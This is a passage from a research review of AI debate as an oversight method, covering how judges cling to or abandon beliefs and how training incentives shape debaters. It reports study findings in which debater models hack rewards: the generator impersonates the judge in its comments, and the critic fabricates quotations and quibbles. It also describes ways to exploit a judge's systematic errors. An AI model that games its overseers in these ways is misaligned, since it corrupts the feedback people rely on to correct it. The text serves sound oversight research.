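| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 13 of 172 (8%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 of 30 (43%) | 6 of 165 (4%) |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 27 (30%) | 42 of 163 (26%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 14 (43%) | 12 of 186 (6%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 16 (63%) | 40 of 191 (21%) |

All five models fixed a smaller share of the installed mistakes, though the difference for GPT-4o is small. The clearest example is GPT-5.2, which chose the right side 90.4% of the time without an installed belief but only 5.6% of the time with a false one, on the same debates. It could evidently recognise the better case, so obedience is the simplest explanation for why it rejected it.

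The test isn't decisive, because a model's own mistake about the 1970s ban may be an isolated slip, whereas an installed mistake follows from a general belief that also counts against the correction. A person who sincerely believed that supersonic aircraft don't exist would also be harder to convince about the ban than someone who had merely misremembered it. The test is also limited by the small number of mistakes the models made on their own.

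The judges' confidence depended much more on whether a verdict matched their installed belief than on whether it was correct. In the panel experiments, when the researchers estimated both effects together, judges were 10.0 points more confident in verdicts that matched the belief than in those that didn't, and 3.5 points more confident in correct verdicts than in wrong ones. The second difference hints that the judges had some ability to distinguish correct verdicts from wrong ones.

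Carro and colleagues tried to install beliefs in the three small open models without stating them in a prompt. They changed the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. They first prompted each model to answer 50 science questions as people likely to hold the true beliefs, such as a physicist, or the false ones, such as a sceptic with a fear of flying. They then found the direction in which those activations differed from the ones behind the model's ordinary answers. While the model judged, they adjusted its activations at eight layers:

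h′ = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here h is the original activation, v is the persona's direction (with length 1), ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h points in that direction, and τ is the minimum for ⟨h, v⟩. If ⟨h, v⟩ is 2 and τ is 5, the formula adds 3 units of v. If ⟨h, v⟩ is already above 5, nothing changes.

This procedure, called persona capping, would have been the best answer to the objection if it had worked, but on its own it mostly failed to install the false beliefs. Llama and Qwen agreed with the intended false belief only 34% and 37% of the time, so they still gave the right answer on about two-thirds of the claims. Adding the belief prompt raised agreement among erroneous judges to between 62% and 93% across the three models, but the judges were then being instructed what to believe again.

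Gemma did adopt the false view with capping alone, agreeing with it 77% of the time. After debate, the accuracy of its erroneous judges rose from 23.1% to 34.7%, while that of its grounded judges fell from 61.5% to 28.4%. This is the opposite of hardening, but it may be weak evidence about belief. Capping seems to have damaged Gemma's knowledge, since the grounded judges' accuracy before debate was already below the 72.3% that Gemma scored without capping. The order of the arguments also strongly affected its verdicts.

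So the activation experiments don't support the claim that debate strengthens a sincerely held false belief. The prompted experiments are better evidence of how judges behave when someone assigns them a viewpoint, which matters for developers who give judges personas or a company's official position. The results without installed beliefs are a better guide to how debate affects a judge's own mistakes.

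A stronger test could train the false belief into the judge. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes doing this by generating articles, textbooks and other documents that treat a false claim as true, then training the model on them. The judge would then hold the belief without being told to. None of the debate studies here used this method.

### People corrected more mistakes than they made

The human judges first said which general statement about a topic they believed, and the researchers kept the numbers of judges with grounded and erroneous beliefs roughly equal. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% among 92 people (p = 0.028 after correction). Consultancy left accuracy almost unchanged among 80 people, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

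After a debate, people dropped 4 of their 38 right verdicts and fixed 19 of their 54 wrong ones. After a consultancy, they dropped 18 of 41 and fixed 16 of 39. The second debater had little effect on how often people fixed wrong verdicts but prevented most of the losses of right ones. Consultancy nevertheless raised people's confidence more, from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 for debate.

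Judges with mistaken beliefs accounted for most of the improvement under debate. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, although that change alone was not significant after correction (p = 0.163). When the second question was about a different claim on the same topic, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which was not significantly above chance. The main result is less impressive as a final score than as a gain, because the group started below 50%. Its final score was 57.6%, and 92 people answering by coin toss would score at least that far from 50%, in either direction, about one time in six.

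The paper's title contrasts humans, who correct their judgments through debate, with weaker models, which do not. That fairly describes how the scores changed, but the commercial models without installed beliefs finished at 79–96%, far above the humans, and had fewer mistakes to fix. People may have been easier to correct because they were less committed. Their average starting confidence was 58, compared with about 86 for Claude Sonnet 4 even without an installed belief. Less confident people gained about four points more from debate than confident ones, but this difference could have been chance. The experiment therefore can't show whether people were easier to correct because they were human or because they were less sure.

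### What happens when judges discuss the debate

Carro and colleagues also put judges on panels of three or seven, where grounded judges outnumbered erroneous ones by one or the reverse. The judges read the debate, gave verdicts, discussed them for three rounds and decided again.

Discussion undid the effect of the debate. In panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges, debate raised grounded judges from 91.2% to 97.1%, and discussion then lowered them to 84.7%. Erroneous judges fell from 10.9% to 3.9% and then rose to 15.3%. Like agents in multi-agent debate, judges were much more likely to switch when they were outnumbered. Those in the minority changed their verdict 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach agreement, the rates were 53.8% and 5.1%.

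Whether the truth had an advantage depended on who sat on the panel.

| Panel | Grounded minority judges who switched | Erroneous minority judges who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels made up of copies of one model, a lone correct judge abandoned its verdict more often than a lone mistaken one, but the reverse was true in mixed panels. This reversal was statistically significant for panels of seven (p < 0.001) but not for panels of three (p = 0.21). In seven-judge mixed panels, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006).

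Diversity may have had this effect without improving the arguments. The installed false belief took hold least well in the mixed panels, so their mistaken judges may have been less committed to it from the start. The judges also differed in model and demographic identity, and the experiment can't show which difference helped.

Requiring agreement had the worst effect, lowering accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022), mainly in panels where most judges were grounded. But the researchers counted panels that never agreed as wrong. About 16 of the 386 panels failed to agree, and 24 went from a right majority to a wrong or missing verdict, so up to two-thirds of those 24 could have deadlocked rather than agreed on the wrong answer.

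Voting without discussion avoided that loss but couldn't overcome a shared false belief. Three-judge panels with a grounded majority voted correctly 95.5% of the time after debate, compared with 12.1% for panels with an erroneous majority. Panels of seven judges did not do significantly better.

People gained more from voting. When Carro and colleagues put the individual human verdicts into groups of three, the majority's accuracy rose from 43.1% before debate to 62.5% after it, and to 65.3% when more confident judges got more weight (p = 0.028 for both gains). In live discussions among people, accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, while confidence rose from 66 to 71.

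### Real convictions about Covid

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied how people judge factual claims about Covid, a subject on which many hold strong views. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. One question was whether homemade cloth masks block droplets less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultant. It could cite reliable and unreliable web sources, and it answered the judges' questions over three rounds.

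Across 448 sessions of each kind, debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Mainstream judges' accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% under debate but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% under consultancy. Sceptics improved under both, from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with consultancy, and the difference between their two final scores was not significant (p = 0.2).

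The two groups began with nearly the same accuracy, so a person's general view of Covid was a poor predictor of whether they would judge a particular claim correctly. For example, the claim about cloth masks is true, but somebody who trusts masks might reject it and somebody who distrusts them might accept it. The groups are therefore not equivalent to grounded and erroneous judges. The experiment tests people with strong convictions, but unlike Carro and colleagues' experiment, it does not make those convictions favor the wrong answer.

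Rahman and colleagues also report separate results for when the consultant was right and when it was wrong, which show both failures most clearly. The table covers sessions in which the consultant argued against the judge's first verdict.

| Judges | Dropped a right verdict for a wrong consultant | Fixed a wrong verdict with a right consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 60.5% | 77.5% |
| Sceptical | 39.1% | 72.1% |
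| All | 50.7% | 74.7% |

Judges abandoned half of their correct verdicts after hearing from a single consultant who was wrong. They moved to the consultant's side in about 60% of the sessions where the two disagreed, although the paper suggests that disagreement often makes people resist. When the consultant agreed with a judge's mistake, the judge switched to the right answer only 18.9% of the time. The rate was 9.3% for mainstream judges and 27.7% for sceptics, which suggests that the sceptics were less inclined to trust the consultant whichever side it took.

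A comparison across both studies shows what the second debater changed. The percentages come from the published accuracies and changes of verdict.

| Judges | Right verdicts dropped: debate / consultancy | Wrong verdicts fixed: debate / consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues' human judges | 11% / 44% | 35% / 41% |
| Rahman and colleagues' mainstream judges | 13% / 36% | 43% / 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no installed belief | 10% / 14% | 18% / 23% |
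| Claude Sonnet 4, installed beliefs | 15% / 28% | 13% / 22% |

When the judges were people, debate prevented most of the capitulation seen in consultancy and left the correction rate about the same. When the judge was Claude Sonnet 4 with installed beliefs, debate reduced capitulation and correction by similar proportions, so the judge changed its verdict less often without becoming more accurate.

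Practice and selection could account for part of debate's advantage with human judges in the Covid study. Participants did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then chose 51 of the 68 for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Carro and colleagues avoided both problems by having each person judge only one session.

### Models that imitate the believers

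Rahman and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the demographic details and Covid beliefs of their human participants. After debate, these persona judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. The humans scored 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%.

The beliefs that Carro and colleagues gave their judges had a very different effect from personas, keeping average accuracy near 50–60%. Their prompts stated a belief that favored one of the two answers and told the judge not to use its general knowledge. A persona that distrusts vaccines usually doesn't imply whether a claim about droplets is true, so the model can still use its general knowledge.

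The personas also matched people's judgments only loosely. After debate, a persona judge agreed with the corresponding human verdict 66.1% of the time. Two independent judges with accuracies of 78.5% and 70.1% would agree on about 61% of true-or-false claims because both are usually right. GPT-4o without a persona agreed with the humans slightly more often, at 67.9%. A high score for persona judges is therefore weak evidence about how people with those beliefs would respond to a debate.

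The researchers also tested GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 7B without personas on both Covid and climate claims. A consultant arguing for the correct answer raised both models' accuracy, and one arguing for the wrong answer lowered it sharply, much as with the human judges. GPT-4o did better with a stronger consultant and worse with a weaker one, while Qwen followed strong and weak consultants about equally. Debate made both models' accuracy more stable, although GPT-4o's results still depended on whether the correct debater spoke first. The climate results are harder to interpret because about 80% of those claims were true, so a judge that accepted every claim would have scored about 80% without following any argument.

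## How each failure changes which debater wins

The judge's verdicts determine the debaters' rewards, so what the debaters learn depends on whether the judge clings to its first belief or abandons it. A short calculation with invented numbers illustrates the difference, though nobody has fitted it to a real debate judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* gives an earlier, more general mathematical framework.

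### A simple model of the judge

Start with the judge's odds, before the debate, that the true answer is right. Let L be the likelihood ratio of the arguments, meaning how many times more likely the judge would be to hear them if that answer were right than if its rival were. L is above 1 when the honest debater has made the better case and below 1 when the dishonest one has. If the judge gives the arguments a weight w, then

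final odds = prior odds × L^w.

A rational judge has a weight of 1. A judge with a lower weight reacts too little to the debate, and one with a higher weight reacts too much.

Suppose a judge is 80% sure of the wrong answer, so its odds for the truth are 1 to 4, and it then hears honest arguments with a likelihood ratio of 6. A rational judge's odds become 6 to 4, or 60%, and the honest debater wins. An entrenched judge with a weight of 0.5 multiplies its odds by only √6, or about 2.4, so it ends at 38% and keeps the wrong answer.

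Now suppose a judge is 80% sure of the right answer and hears a misleading argument with a ratio of 1/2. A rational judge falls to 67% and keeps its verdict. A judge with a weight of 2.5 falls to 41% and drops it, which is capitulation. (Kumaran and colleagues measured an overreaction of similar size when Gemma received opposing advice, though they measured changes in confidence, not in odds.)

The table gives the judge's final belief in the true answer for every combination of these numbers.

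| Belief in the truth before the debate | Ratio of the arguments | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 91% | 96% | over 99% |
| 80% | 1/2 | 74% | 67% | 41% |
| 20% | 6 | 38% | 60% | 96% |
| 20% | 1/2 | 15% | 11% | 4% |

A higher weight always helps the honest debater when the ratio is 6, and a lower weight always does when it is 1/2. The judge's prior belief affects whether the verdict changes, but not which debater benefits from the wrong weight. Overreaction therefore helps the honest debater whenever that debater has argued better, and underreaction helps whenever the dishonest debater has. If the truth is usually easier to defend, as supporters of debate assume, a judge that overreacts to all arguments equally would do less harm than one that underreacts.

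A judge can also become entrenched by starting from an inflated belief, as Gemma did when it could see its own answer. If its confidence in the wrong answer grows from 80% to 90%, arguments with a ratio of 6 raise its confidence in the truth to only 40%, even if it weighs them correctly. This is close to the 38% above, but the two kinds of entrenchment take different amounts of evidence to overcome. A rational judge that starts 80% sure of the wrong answer changes its verdict once the ratio exceeds 4, while the judge with the inflated belief needs more than 9 and the judge that gives arguments half their proper weight needs more than 16.

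### When the judge overreacts only to disagreement

A single weight treats both debaters alike, but Gemma overreacted mainly to advice that contradicted it. Suppose a judge gives a weight of 2.5 to arguments against its current belief and 1 to arguments for it. It is 80% sure of the right answer, and the debaters make equally strong cases, each with a ratio of 3 in its own favour. The arguments should cancel out and leave the judge at 80%, but its belief in the truth falls to 43% and the dishonest debater wins.

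The same judge can favour whoever speaks last. If it starts at 50%, the first speaker's argument raises its confidence in that speaker's side to 75%. The second speaker's equally strong argument contradicts the judge's current leaning, so it gets the higher weight and lowers that confidence to 16%. A rational judge would return to 50%.

Some real judges behave differently. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B strongly favoured the debater who spoke first.

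### What the debaters would learn

Suppose each debater's reward equals the judge's final belief in its side. A judge starts at 20% for the truth, and the honest debater improves its case slightly, raising the ratio from 1 to 1.1. Its reward rises by 0.8 percentage points if the judge's weight is 0.5, by 1.6 points if it is 1, and by 4.1 points if it is 2.5. Debaters would learn slowly to argue well from an entrenched judge, because better arguments barely raise their reward. A capitulating judge rewards better arguments much more, but it also gives the dishonest debater a larger reward for a more misleading case.

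Debaters could also gain from messages that contain no evidence. The formula can't represent this, because an uninformative message has a ratio of 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1. A judge that is swayed by insistence or length has misread the ratio. A debater can cause this misreading without saying anything false, because the framing of truthful evidence can change how a judge interprets it (*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, 2026). In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that manipulative styles of argument moved human judges 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

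The incentives change again if debaters can choose which answer to defend. In the first example, where the judge starts with 80% probability on the wrong answer, a rational judge awards 60 points for defending the truth and 40 for opposing it. The entrenched judge awards 38 and 62, so a debater does better by defending the answer the judge already favors. In the second example, the rational judge awards 67 points for the truth and 33 for the misleading case, while the capitulating judge awards 41 and 59. If a judge overreacted only to disagreement, debaters would learn to defend whichever answer it rated less likely.

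A debater can follow either strategy without knowing which answer is true. If the judge's first beliefs are right 80% of the time, a debater that always argues for them will defend the truth on 80% of questions, but the judge will learn nothing new from the debate. A debater that always argues against them will defend the truth on only 20% of questions.

### Debaters that picked the judge's side

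The 2025 study *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* tested whether models choose sides to suit the judge. The researchers asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash for their views on 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions, and kept 145 on which every model gave a consistent view across rewordings. They then described to each model a judge who would probably disagree with it, and asked which side it wanted to defend. For instance, a model that valued duty above retribution had to persuade a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice.

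The models often switched to the side that suited the described judge, but rarely switched when the prompt described no judge. Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, and the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate, so facing an opponent did not reliably make models stand by their own views.

This is how debaters would behave if they expected an entrenched judge. It doesn't show that debate rewards produced the behaviour, because the researchers did no training. They told the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to be objective and never gave it the description, so the debaters were adapting to beliefs it did not necessarily hold. The questions had no correct answers, so we can't say whether switching sides moved the debaters away from the truth.

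All four models won more often when they defended their own views. The researchers take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But a judge that clings to its first verdict could produce the same result. The researchers did not measure the views of Haiku, the judge, and if it shared the debaters' moral leanings, a debater that defended its own view would also have been defending Haiku's.

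Two other results make this explanation plausible. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being told which model wrote them, it rated those that went against the writer's own view as clearer and more relevant, yet debaters arguing against their own view lost more often. Haiku also tended to choose the same side of a question whichever models argued, on average in 77.7% of consultancies, 85.9% of debates where the speakers took turns and 84.5% of debates where they argued simultaneously. If these figures are the share of the more common verdict on each question, choosing at random would give about 64%, 61% and 58%, given the number of verdicts per question.

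A judge that keeps picking the same side may be clinging to its first verdict, or that side may be easier to defend and would win before any competent judge. To tell which, an experimenter would need to ask Haiku for its view before each debate.

When the speakers took turns, the second speaker had a clear advantage in five of the six pairings of models. This may be because nobody could answer the second speaker's final argument. Part of the advantage could also come from the choice of sides. If the model that chose a side also spoke first, it would often have been arguing against its own view, and models were less persuasive when they did that.

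### Early experiments with hidden evidence

The early experiments that made debate look promising gave the debaters evidence that the judge could not see. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan and colleagues, used questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters had the text, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the experimenters had verified. Debate helped both human and model judges, and human judges were more accurate than models. Making the debaters more persuasive, for example by having them generate 16 arguments and use the best one, also improved the judges' accuracy.

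In the model above, this means greater persuasiveness strengthened the honest side's case more than the dishonest side's. Verified quotations probably helped, because debaters couldn't invent passages, and if one left out an unfavorable passage, its opponent could quote it.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not significantly outperform asking the weaker judge the question directly. Some of debate's earlier success may therefore have come from giving the judge missing facts rather than getting it to reconsider a belief.

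*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that both 2024 papers found judges did worse in consultancy than in debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half of the time. This shows how capitulation lowers judges' accuracy when nobody answers the consultant, but the comparison also makes consultancy look worse than it might be in practice, since many consultants would not have chosen those wrong answers themselves.

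### When the judge checks the critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoided both issues. The judge saw the whole problem, and no model had to defend an answer it thought wrong. A stronger model proposed a solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In debate, a copy of the stronger model acted as critic and said whether it agreed with the solution and why. In consultancy, the proposer defended its solution and there was no critic.

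The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which weights recognising correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. They also reviewed the judges' written reasoning to see whether each judge had checked the solution for itself. The last column of the table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution.

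| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Judges that checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

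The last two differences could easily be due to chance. The first Qwen gain depends partly on the prompt, and was 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

In consultancy, judges became more willing to accept the proposer's solution whether it was right or wrong. In the three successful pairings, adding a critic reduced the share of wrong solutions they accepted by 7 to 10 points and barely changed how often they rejected correct ones. In training, a judge that accepts a wrong solution rewards the model for producing it. On the code problems, adding a second consultant did not close the gap with debate, so the benefit came from the critic and not just from more computation.

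Among the successful judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-35B accepted too many solutions without hearing arguments, while Opus 4.5 rejected too many. Debate mostly led the first two to reject more wrong solutions and Opus to accept more correct ones. Entrenched judges would have kept their original leanings, and judges that simply gave way to criticism would all have become stricter.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic classifies solutions better than the judge does alone and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised those claims without testing them.

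The first condition could explain these failures by itself. Replacing a judge with an equally accurate critic, or having the judge copy that critic, won't change accuracy. To improve, the judge would have to work out which of them was right when they disagreed. Because both conditions failed in the same pairings, the experiment can't show how much checking contributes. There were only five pairings, and the successful ones also involved the most capable models.

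A good score also doesn't prove that the judge resisted pressure. In the successful pairings, the judge's score ended within three points of the critic's, but we would see the same result if the judge copied a well-informed critic every time. The reviews of the judges' reasoning are the main evidence against copying, though the checking rates in the table cover only correct verdicts. If a judge did copy its critic, capitulation would help while the critic remained honest and accurate, but a critic that learned to win by other means could get the judge to accept any verdict.

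Further argument barely affected these judges. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, leaving only the opening statements, the verdicts in the successful pairings stayed the same 94–99% of the time. The judges therefore showed no sign of being swayed by a debater who persisted or spoke last. But the critics were free to agree with the proposer and had not been trained to win, so they had little reason to bluff. Elasky and colleagues did not test whether rebuttals are useful in training.

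### What happened when the judge's rewards trained the debaters

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did train the debaters. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses one model's verdicts as rewards for another. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better, for example by exploiting the judge's mistakes. The researchers used competition-style maths problems with known answers and reserved the answers for evaluation.

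In each debate, a generator called Alice wrote a solution, and a critic called Bob responded. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned both roles. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. In the ordinary RLAIF baseline, the judge saw Alice's solution without a critic's response.

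In the baseline, where the judge gives way to a single speaker, the generator, Alice, learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. She also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less closely related to the truth. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

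With Bob present, the judge's verdicts were much more stable. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded her directly for correct answers. The two-point gain over the baseline is small, but her accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

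Bob's incentives were worse, because he got more reward whenever the judge rejected Alice's answer, even if it was correct. By the time Alice was right about three times out of four, Bob's incentive was usually to argue against a correct answer. One version of his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often conceded. By the end he rarely conceded, whichever prompt he had, and he relied partly on quibbles about the wording of the problem.

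Without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate. The judge now capitulated to the critic instead of the generator. If Bob always wins, Alice gets roughly the same reward for right and wrong answers, so she has no incentive to solve the problem. Limiting Bob's critiques to between 50 and 150 words restored the balance, though at 150 words he became more aggressive and sometimes still dominated. The limits also kept him from explaining subtle errors fully. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will normally learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it. They contrast their result with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the generator's accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

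In preliminary tests, debate with a fixed critic, one that did not learn alongside Alice, did no better than the baseline. The single critique before the verdict that Elasky and colleagues suggest may therefore work for labelling existing answers but fail as a training reward once the generator adapts to it.

### Bluffing, rebuttals and a judge that won't move

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. Bob began inventing quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him.

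Allowing Alice a rebuttal made the judge more accurate and raised Alice's accuracy almost to the level she reached with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. With the stronger judge, a rebuttal did not help, which agrees with Elasky and colleagues' finding.

The log-odds model suggests why a reply can help. With a weight of 2.5, a misleading argument with a ratio of 1/2 takes the judge from 80% to 41%. If Alice then makes an honest reply with a ratio of 2 and the judge overrates it just as much, its belief returns to 80%. Overreaction does less damage when both sides can benefit from it. But a judge that overreacts to the latest speaker would now favour Alice whether or not she was right, and she did use capital letters and accusations in her reply. The judge nevertheless paid more attention to the mathematics after her reply, so her advantage doesn't seem to have come only from speaking last.

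One experiment offers weak evidence that judges cling to a first verdict. Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for getting the judge to the correct verdict, whether by defending Alice's answer or attacking it, and he learned slowly. When they instead rewarded him for classifying the solutions himself, he became accurate, so he could find the correct verdict but had trouble getting the judge to accept it.

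The researchers suggest that the judge may have been stubborn or that its feedback may have been noisy. Under the model, a stubborn judge would slow learning because better arguments hardly change the reward. Random votes could also hide the benefit of a better argument. The repeated votes could help separate these explanations, since a stubborn judge would tend to repeat a wrong verdict, while a noisy one would split its votes.

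Rewards can also improve debaters' behaviour. When the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction and she reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. Apparently, she could win more easily by solving the problem than by defending a deliberate mistake. However, training with the weakened judge did not stop Bob from fabricating errors when his prompt told him to mislead, because the fabrications helped him win.

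These results come from mathematics, where a judge can check many claims for itself, and from models that were more than a year old when the paper appeared. On questions of value or open-ended research, a judge would be able to check fewer claims, and false objections might be harder to expose.

### Mistakes a debater can look for

Averaging eight votes reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. Carro and colleagues report that *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) showed how such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. In recursive debate, the debaters break a hard question into smaller claims until they reach one the judge can decide.

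A dishonest debater can then try to steer the argument towards a claim the judge gets wrong. Suppose a judge is right about 95% of claims, its errors are independent, and the debater can choose which of 20 claims to rest its case on. There is a 64% chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of them. This figure is only an illustration, because the debater would also have to find that claim and make the whole question depend on it.

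Voudouris and colleagues argue that a judge's average accuracy matters less than its reliability on the claims an adversary can steer the debate toward. The experiments by Carro and colleagues did not measure this, because their debaters had to defend fixed statements and could not search for the judge's weak points. A judge that clings to its first verdict would be vulnerable wherever its false beliefs are predictable, while one that gives in easily would be vulnerable to confident objections that are hard to check.

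## Attempts to correct both failures at once

Training a judge to resist objections can reduce capitulation, but unless the judge can tell good objections from bad ones, it will keep more of its wrong verdicts as well as more of its right ones.

Suppose training lowers the share of right verdicts the judge drops from c to c′, and the share of wrong verdicts it fixes from r to r′. Its accuracy after a challenge then changes by

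a(c − c′) − (1 − a)(r − r′),

so the training helps only if (r − r′)/(c − c′) is less than a/(1 − a). A judge that is right 80% of the time can afford to lose up to four points of r for every point it takes off c. At 50%, it can afford only one.

Take the judge from the first worked example, with c at 15% and r at 40%, and suppose training halves both. If its first verdicts are right 80% of the time, its accuracy after a challenge rises from 76% to 78%. If they are right 60% of the time, it falls from 67% to 63.5%. Halving both rates halves the effect of the challenge, whether that effect was good or bad. At the extreme, the judge ignores every challenge and its accuracy stays at a, the accuracy of its first verdicts. To do better than that, it needs a higher ratio of r to c, which means becoming more selective about which verdicts it changes.

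### Pairing cases to resist with cases to accept

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tried to teach this selectivity with a method they call persuasion-balanced training. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, discussed trivia questions. At each turn, a model wrote several replies under different instructions. The persuader was told to argue from logic, emotion or its own credibility, and the listener was told to be stubborn or agreeable. The replies formed a tree of possible conversations, each up to four turns long.

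The researchers then scored every reply by where it led:

score = (1 if the reply's answer is right, otherwise 0) + the scores of all direct follow-ups.

Suppose one speaker has the right answer and the other objects. A reply that holds firm and leads to two more right answers scores 3, while a reply that gives in and leads to none scores 0. Training on this pair teaches the model to resist. When the speaker is wrong and the objection is right, accepting it will usually score higher, so the model learns to accept. Pairs that teach resistance were more common, so the researchers discarded some of them to balance the two kinds. They trained the models on the preferred replies, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

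For comparison, they trained other copies only on the pairs to resist or only on the pairs to accept. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates, assuming first answers are right 50% or 80% of the time.

| Model | Training | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers fixed | Final accuracy from 50% | Final accuracy from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 74.7% | 65.6% | 45% | 33% |
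| Mistral 7B | Accept only | 79.1% | 62.6% | 42% | 29% |
| Mistral 7B | Resist only | 35.3% | 22.4% | 44% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | Balanced | 47.0% | 59.2% | 56% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 72.9% | 59.2% | 43% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Accept only | 72.4% | 57.4% | 43% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Resist only | 45.3% | 19.4% | 37% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Balanced | 38.3% | 60.2% | 61% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 45.5% | 61.5% | 58% | 56% |
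| Llama 3.1 70B | Accept only | 58.3% | 66.2% | 54% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Resist only | 49.3% | 13.7% | 32% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Balanced | 19.6% | 68.7% | 75% | 78% |

At these rates, resist-only training would help Mistral if more than 52% of its first answers were right, and Llama 3.1 8B if more than 59% were. It would hurt the 70B model at any starting accuracy, because it fixed far fewer wrong answers and didn't keep more of its right ones. In a separate test, the 70B model refused to answer questions at all after some resist-only runs.

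Balanced training gave the best result for every model on the test, where half of the first answers were correct. If 80% were correct, Mistral would do slightly better with resist-only training, and even the balanced 70B model would lose two points of accuracy when challenged. These calculations assume that the rates at which models change right and wrong answers don't depend on starting accuracy. The first answers in the test also came from stored dialogues, so a model sometimes had to defend or abandon an answer it would never have given.

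The 70B model did well on other tests. When asked "Are you sure?", the untrained version's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%, while the balanced version's stayed at about 73%. Balanced training also reduced how often an adversary persuaded the model to accept misinformation, from 60.8% to 22.7%. For Mistral, that rate fell only slightly, from 44.0% to 41.8%, and both smaller models became easier to mislead on questions about common misconceptions.

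Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also found that the probabilities the balanced Llama 3.1 8B gave to the two answers predicted about 96% of its decisions about whether to change its answer. Once those probabilities were known, neither the new answer's correctness nor how confident the other speaker sounded significantly affected the decision. Relying on which answer seems more plausible works well if the model knows the subject. But a judge that finds a false answer plausible would go on defending it, so this training offers little help with the false general beliefs that Carro and colleagues studied.

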